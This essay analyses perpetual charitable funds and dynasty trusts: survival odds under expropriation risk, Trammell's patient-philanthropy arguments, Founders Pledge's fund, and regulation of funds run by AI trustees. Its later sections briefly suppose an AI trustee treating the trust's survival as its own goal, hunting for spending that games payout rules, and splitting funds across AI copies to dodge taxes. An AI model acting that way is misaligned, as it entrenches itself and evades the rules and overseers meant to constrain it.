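With a risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of lasting 200 years is e^(−0.005 × 200) = e^(−1), or about 37%.

The 0.5% is Philip Trammell's estimate, from the podcast interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). It covers expropriation and value drift. Trammell called it very tentative and based it on a cursory look at institutions of the past thousand years whose founders wanted them to last. He left out family trusts, which he thought had done quite badly, so the risk for a dynasty trust is probably higher. He also suggested trying rates of 0.1% and 2%, which give very different results.

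| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 14% | 2% | About 2 in a billion |

When a fund's annual risk of failure is uncertain, its chance of surviving long is higher than the average risk suggests. If annual risks of 0.1% and 2% are equally likely, the fund has a 42% chance of lasting 200 years. If the risk were known to be 1.05%, the average of the two, the chance would be only 12%.

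The writer gwern thinks Trammell is far too hopeful. In *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, gwern argues that nearly all founders of temples, monasteries and waqfs meant them to be permanent, but most disappeared. Oxford and Cambridge colleges survived because property rights in England were unusually continuous. Trammell replies that these failures were not independent. One conquest can end thousands of waqfs at once, so their disappearance may be evidence of a single disaster rather than thousands. He is right that this makes the historical record a less precise guide to the yearly risk, but it does not make the risk low, and a new fund could be caught in a similar disaster.

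The risk of seizure may also rise as a fund grows, because a government gains more by taking a larger fund. Waqfs held much of the Middle East's farmland before modern states took control of them. Trammell accepts the concern but is unsure how strong the effect is, since a large fund can also spend more on lawyers and lobbying. He suggests that many donors could each have their own fund, which would attract less hostility than one fund with "some rich person's name on it".

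Trammell thinks AI monitoring might make property rights more secure, but a government could use the same technology to find hidden assets and seize them.

### Does it help to spread the assets?

If a founder divides a fund equally among five countries, each with an independent 0.5% yearly risk of seizure, the chance that at least one part lasts 200 years is 90%, compared with 37% for a fund held in one such country. The expected fraction of the assets that survives is 37% either way, so dividing the fund makes total loss less likely but doesn't reduce the average loss.

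A trustee who keeps rebalancing does better. If one country seizes its share of the fund, the trustee can divide what remains among the other countries and add a new one. With enough countries, a small risk of losing everything becomes a steady loss of about 0.5% a year, much like a fee.

This protection is weaker against events that would hit every country at once, such as a world war or an international agreement to break up old fortunes. If half of the 0.5% risk comes from such events, the chance that anything survives falls from 90% to about 60%. Spreading the assets also does not remove the risk of having a trustee in one country, where a court can order the trustee to hand over property held abroad.

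### Why the average can mislead

The average result can look excellent even when almost every fund fails. If surviving funds grow at a rate r, the average value of all the original funds, counting the failures as zero, is

V₀ · e^((r − h)t)

The average value of such funds, counting failed ones as zero, rises over time whenever the yearly return is greater than the yearly risk of losing everything. Suppose 1,000 funds each earn 2% a year after inflation, compounded continuously, and have a 0.5% yearly risk of losing everything. After 1,000 years, about 993 have failed and each of the seven survivors has grown about 485 million-fold, so the average across all 1,000 is about 3.3 million times the starting value.

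A founder who cares only about expected wealth might accept these odds, but one who wants to keep a particular hospital open should not, because the enormous wealth of seven other funds would not help its patients. Judging by the average also means treating a fund's billionth dollar as no less useful than its first.

### The physical limit

Exponential growth cannot continue for ever in a finite world. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, while the Earth intercepts about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would equal that sunlight in about 460 years, or in about 35 years if it grew by 30% a year.

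Growth could continue longer if people used energy more efficiently or collected it in space, but not indefinitely. A fund that began with $1 million and earned 5% a year after inflation for 1,000 years would hold about three trillion times the world's present wealth. At today's ratio of wealth to energy use, an economy of that size would consume about a sixth of the Sun's total output, and it would need all of that output less than 40 years later.

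These limits apply to the whole economy, so a fund's share could keep rising after its real wealth had stopped growing. But that would depend on which assets the fund owned. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources' share of world income is no more than about 5% today. They expect it to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world, though perhaps not for a long time. A fund that owned only machines would then receive very little of the income.

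### The case for letting funds wait

Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money, possibly for centuries, and giving it away when it will do the most good. Its supporters offer two main reasons for waiting. The first is that later donors know more. Nobody could have based a health charity on the germ theory of disease 200 years ago, for example. The second is that most people are impatient, so a patient donor can buy future resources cheaply. Trammell gives the example of land, where a 100-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning it outright, so a buyer who lets someone else have the land for the first century pays only about 10%.

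Trammell's rule of thumb is that patient donors should spend a fraction of their assets each year equal to their discount rate, if each doubling of spending does the same amount of extra good and the present is a typical time. This rate combines the yearly risks of extinction, expropriation and value drift, and does not treat future people's welfare as less important. The return on investments does not affect the fraction, because a higher return makes waiting more rewarding but also makes donors richer later, when each extra dollar will do less good.

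With a discount rate of 0.5%, a $10 million fund would spend $50,000 in its first year. If it earned 5% after inflation, it would grow by about 4.5% a year. After 200 years, if it survived, it would spend about $330 million a year.

Patient donors have more reason to wait when less patient donors fund the same cause. If the others already spend heavily on it, extra money does little good now and may do much more after theirs has run out. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) finds that a patient donor often does best to save everything until rich enough to subsidise the others' future spending. It concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

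Under Trammell's rule the fund spends something every year, and even the donor who saves everything at first does so in order to spend later, so the argument does not support a fund that only ever grows. In the interview he said there was about a one in three chance that he would later favour less saving. He also agreed that people who expect AI to transform society soon have a strong reason to spend now, both to reduce its dangers and because charity may be of little use in a very rich world.

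#### A fund built on the idea

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, modelled a shorter wait. Its *Investing to give report* (2020) compares giving $1 million now with investing it for ten years. The model multiplies three factors: the investment return, the chance that the money still goes to effective charities, and the change in how much good a dollar can do.

Founders Pledge estimated that waiting had a 70% chance of doing more good than giving now, and would do nine times as much on average. The 90% range ran from a tenth as much good to nearly 40 times as much. Most of the high average comes from expected advances in knowledge, and the forecasts of those advances came from a survey of experts. The estimate is therefore weak support for waiting even ten years, and it provides little evidence about waiting for centuries, when value drift and expropriation matter far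 more.

In October 2021 the organisation launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund with $1 million. Trammell sits on its management committee. According to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund has about $3.25 million invested, which is mainly being held for exceptional opportunities, and gives away less than 1% a year in the meantime. Its 2025 grant was $5,393 to METR, a group that measures AI capabilities. The committee evidently does not think that developments in AI justify spending most of the fund yet.

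*Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* (Hoeijmakers, 2021) says the fund is supposed to become a separate charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million. An earlier proposal, *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* (Hoeijmakers, 2020), suggested the legal objective of "maximum benefit to all sentient beings". This leaves room for new moral ideas, but it is so open-ended that a trustee could use it to justify almost any grant, or a decision to make none.

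### The claims of the living

Thomas Jefferson wrote that the earth was made "for the use of the living and not of the dead", a line that The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free—Forever* uses against dynasty trusts. On this view, ownership is a right that living people give one another, and it should not let someone control resources for centuries after death. The article also cites the legal scholar Ray Madoff's work documenting the growing legal power of the dead and Thomas Piketty's warning that the past "tends to devour the future".

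*That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (2023), a chapter on philanthropy and dead-hand control, takes its title from Jefferson's best-known version of the principle. A usufruct is a right to use property and take its income without using up the property. Read this way, the principle would make it wrong for a founder to forbid later generations to use a fund's income, but also for a generation to consume everything it inherited.

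Supporters of patient funds can reply that the money will benefit people who are alive when the trustees spend it, but a founder who knows nothing about those people decides what they will receive. The founder's values may also be mistaken. Wiblin and colleagues discuss the Rhodes scholarships, which at first excluded women and which the trustees could not open to them on their own authority. A human trustee may do good by quietly ignoring a bad instruction. A perfectly faithful AI trustee would never do this, so a founder's moral errors matter more as AI trustees become more faithful.

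The history of the seized Church land gives the critics some economic support. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021) report in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* that monastic land could not be sold before the dissolution, and that the seizure created a market in it. In *The Effects of Land Redistribution*, Finley, Franck and Johnson (2021) found that French districts where more land changed hands had more productive farms in 1841 and 1852 and invested more in irrigation, but that their advantage faded during the nineteenth century as other districts caught up. These studies are evidence against keeping land off the market, but they are much less relevant to a modern trust whose trustee can sell any asset.

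#### Do present needs matter more?

A person who dies of malaria this year cannot benefit from a larger fund in 2126. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion directly to poor people. If they invested it all in a global index fund at 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion after a century. So the money can compound without the donor holding it. If the recipients spend it on food or a new roof instead, that suggests they need the money more now.

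This is a good argument against saving on behalf of people alive today. It is weaker against saving for people in 2126, because today's recipients cannot speak for them and might leave them nothing. Founders Pledge estimates a 70% chance that waiting ten years does more good than giving now, but only 50% for donors who care mainly about the current generation.

There is a reasonable case, then, for letting charities save for a time, especially if they can explain what they are waiting for. The case for a fund that never has to spend is much weaker, because it helps neither the living nor their descendants. The harm from waiting too long also depends on the fund's size. A small fund wastes its founder's money, whereas one that owns much of an economy can limit what everyone else does.

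### Time limits

A time limit would force an AI trustee to hand the property to somebody, even if the trust was doing well. If the recipients were the founder's heirs, the wealth might stay just as concentrated, but living people would decide what to do with it.

Time limits that seem strict today would do little to restrain a fund's growth in an automated economy. At a return of 30% a year, a fund grows about 250-fold in 21 years, the traditional English limit on accumulation. A legislature could instead cap a fund's growth at a multiple of its original value. A founder could avoid either rule by using a company, which need not have an end date, or by moving the trust to a state with no limit. Competition between American states has already weakened their limits on private trusts.

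*Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (Jaag, 2026) models when an end date is worthwhile for a foundation. Letting later managers decide when to close is at least as good as any fixed rule if they share the social objective and their freedom to decide does not affect anyone's earlier effort. An end date helps when managers gain from keeping the foundation open, for example through salaries or prestige. Permanence can be better when early staff would work less hard for an institution that might close.

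An AI trustee draws no salary, which weakens the case for an end date. But the company that supplies the AI might lose its fees if the trust closed, and an AI might come to treat the trust's survival as a goal. Either would make an end date useful for the reason Jaag gives.

### Compulsory spending

Forcing a fund to spend directly slows its compounding. But at the returns Trammell and Patel expect, the 5% minimum for American private foundations would be "close to meaningless". To stop a fund's share of the economy from rising, the payout rate must at least equal the fund's return minus the economy's growth rate. If the fund earns 30% a year and the economy grows by 20%, the fund must pay out at least 10% a year. A useful law would therefore adjust the minimum each year.

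Trammell and Patel suggest a spending minimum for individuals as well. They point out that if the state confiscates whatever people fail to spend, the rule amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level.

The main way around such a rule is to spend on something that resembles investment, such as research and development. An American foundation can also count a grant to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which a donor recommends later grants, toward its required payout, even though the account has no minimum payout. An AI trustee with an open-ended mandate would have reason to look for whatever lawful spending slowed the fund's growth least. Regulators would need to check who benefited from each payment as well as how much the trustee spent.

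### Taxes on capital and inheritance

Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances, as well as a tax on capital whose rate rises steeply with the size of the fortune. People seem to care less about what they leave to heirs than about their own future spending, so a tax on bequests should discourage saving less than a tax on the wealth of the living. But an AI trustee never dies, so an ordinary inheritance tax might never fall due. A legislature would have to tax trusts at regular intervals instead. Britain already charges many family trusts up to 6% of their value every ten years, but that is equivalent to about 0.6% a year and would barely slow a fund earning 30%.

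A fund that consumes nothing would pay no consumption tax. Trammell and Patel note that under a flat consumption tax, capital ownership could still become completely concentrated, even if the government shared the proceeds equally. Owners cannot move land and other natural resources abroad to escape a tax, but as long as those resources earn only about 5% of world income, taxing them cannot raise more than that.

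Other kinds of capital can move, and automation would make this easier. Investors rarely ship old machines abroad, but they can choose where to buy new ones. In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If all new investment goes to the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. Robot factories would not need local workers, and might operate in international waters or in space.

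A national tax might therefore drive capital away without reducing the fund. Trammell and Patel conclude that governments would have to coordinate, but they expect this to become harder, because a tax haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. They tentatively hope that AI will help governments detect cheating and make threats of punishment credible.

A founder could also avoid a progressive tax by splitting the fund. A thousand trusts with $10 million each might together pay much less than one trust with $10 billion, even if copies of the same AI ran them according to the same plan. Trammell recommends something similar to protect funds from seizure. To prevent this tax avoidance, the law would have to tax trusts with the same founder, or under the control of the same AI, as if they were one trust.

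### A living person with power to amend

The law could require every long-term trust to have a living person who can change its terms. This would address unforeseen circumstances and moral mistakes better than a tax would. It might not stop accumulation, because the person might prefer to let the fund grow.

Founders could weaken the power by giving it to a loyal friend, allowing amendments only in rare circumstances, or letting the AI choose each successor. The person holding it might also simply approve whatever the AI recommended. The opposite danger is that someone with wide powers and little supervision takes the money. Wiblin and colleagues mention William MacAskill's suggestion of a committee that replaces one member at a time, which would make a sudden change of aims less likely. For the safeguard to work, founders must not be able to remove it, and at least some committee members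 should be independent of the founder, the trustee and the AI's supplier.

### Bans on AI ownership

A ban on AI ownership would have little effect on a trust, because a human or corporate trustee already holds the property. A ban on letting AI make a trustee's decisions would have more effect and would give courts a person to question and hold responsible. But it would be hard to enforce, since a trustee who signs everything an AI recommends can look much like one who takes advice and agrees with it.

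Even an effective ban on AI trustees would leave human trustees free to accumulate wealth. Britain's National Fund compounded for 94 years under ordinary corporate trustees, and stopped only when a court changed its purpose.
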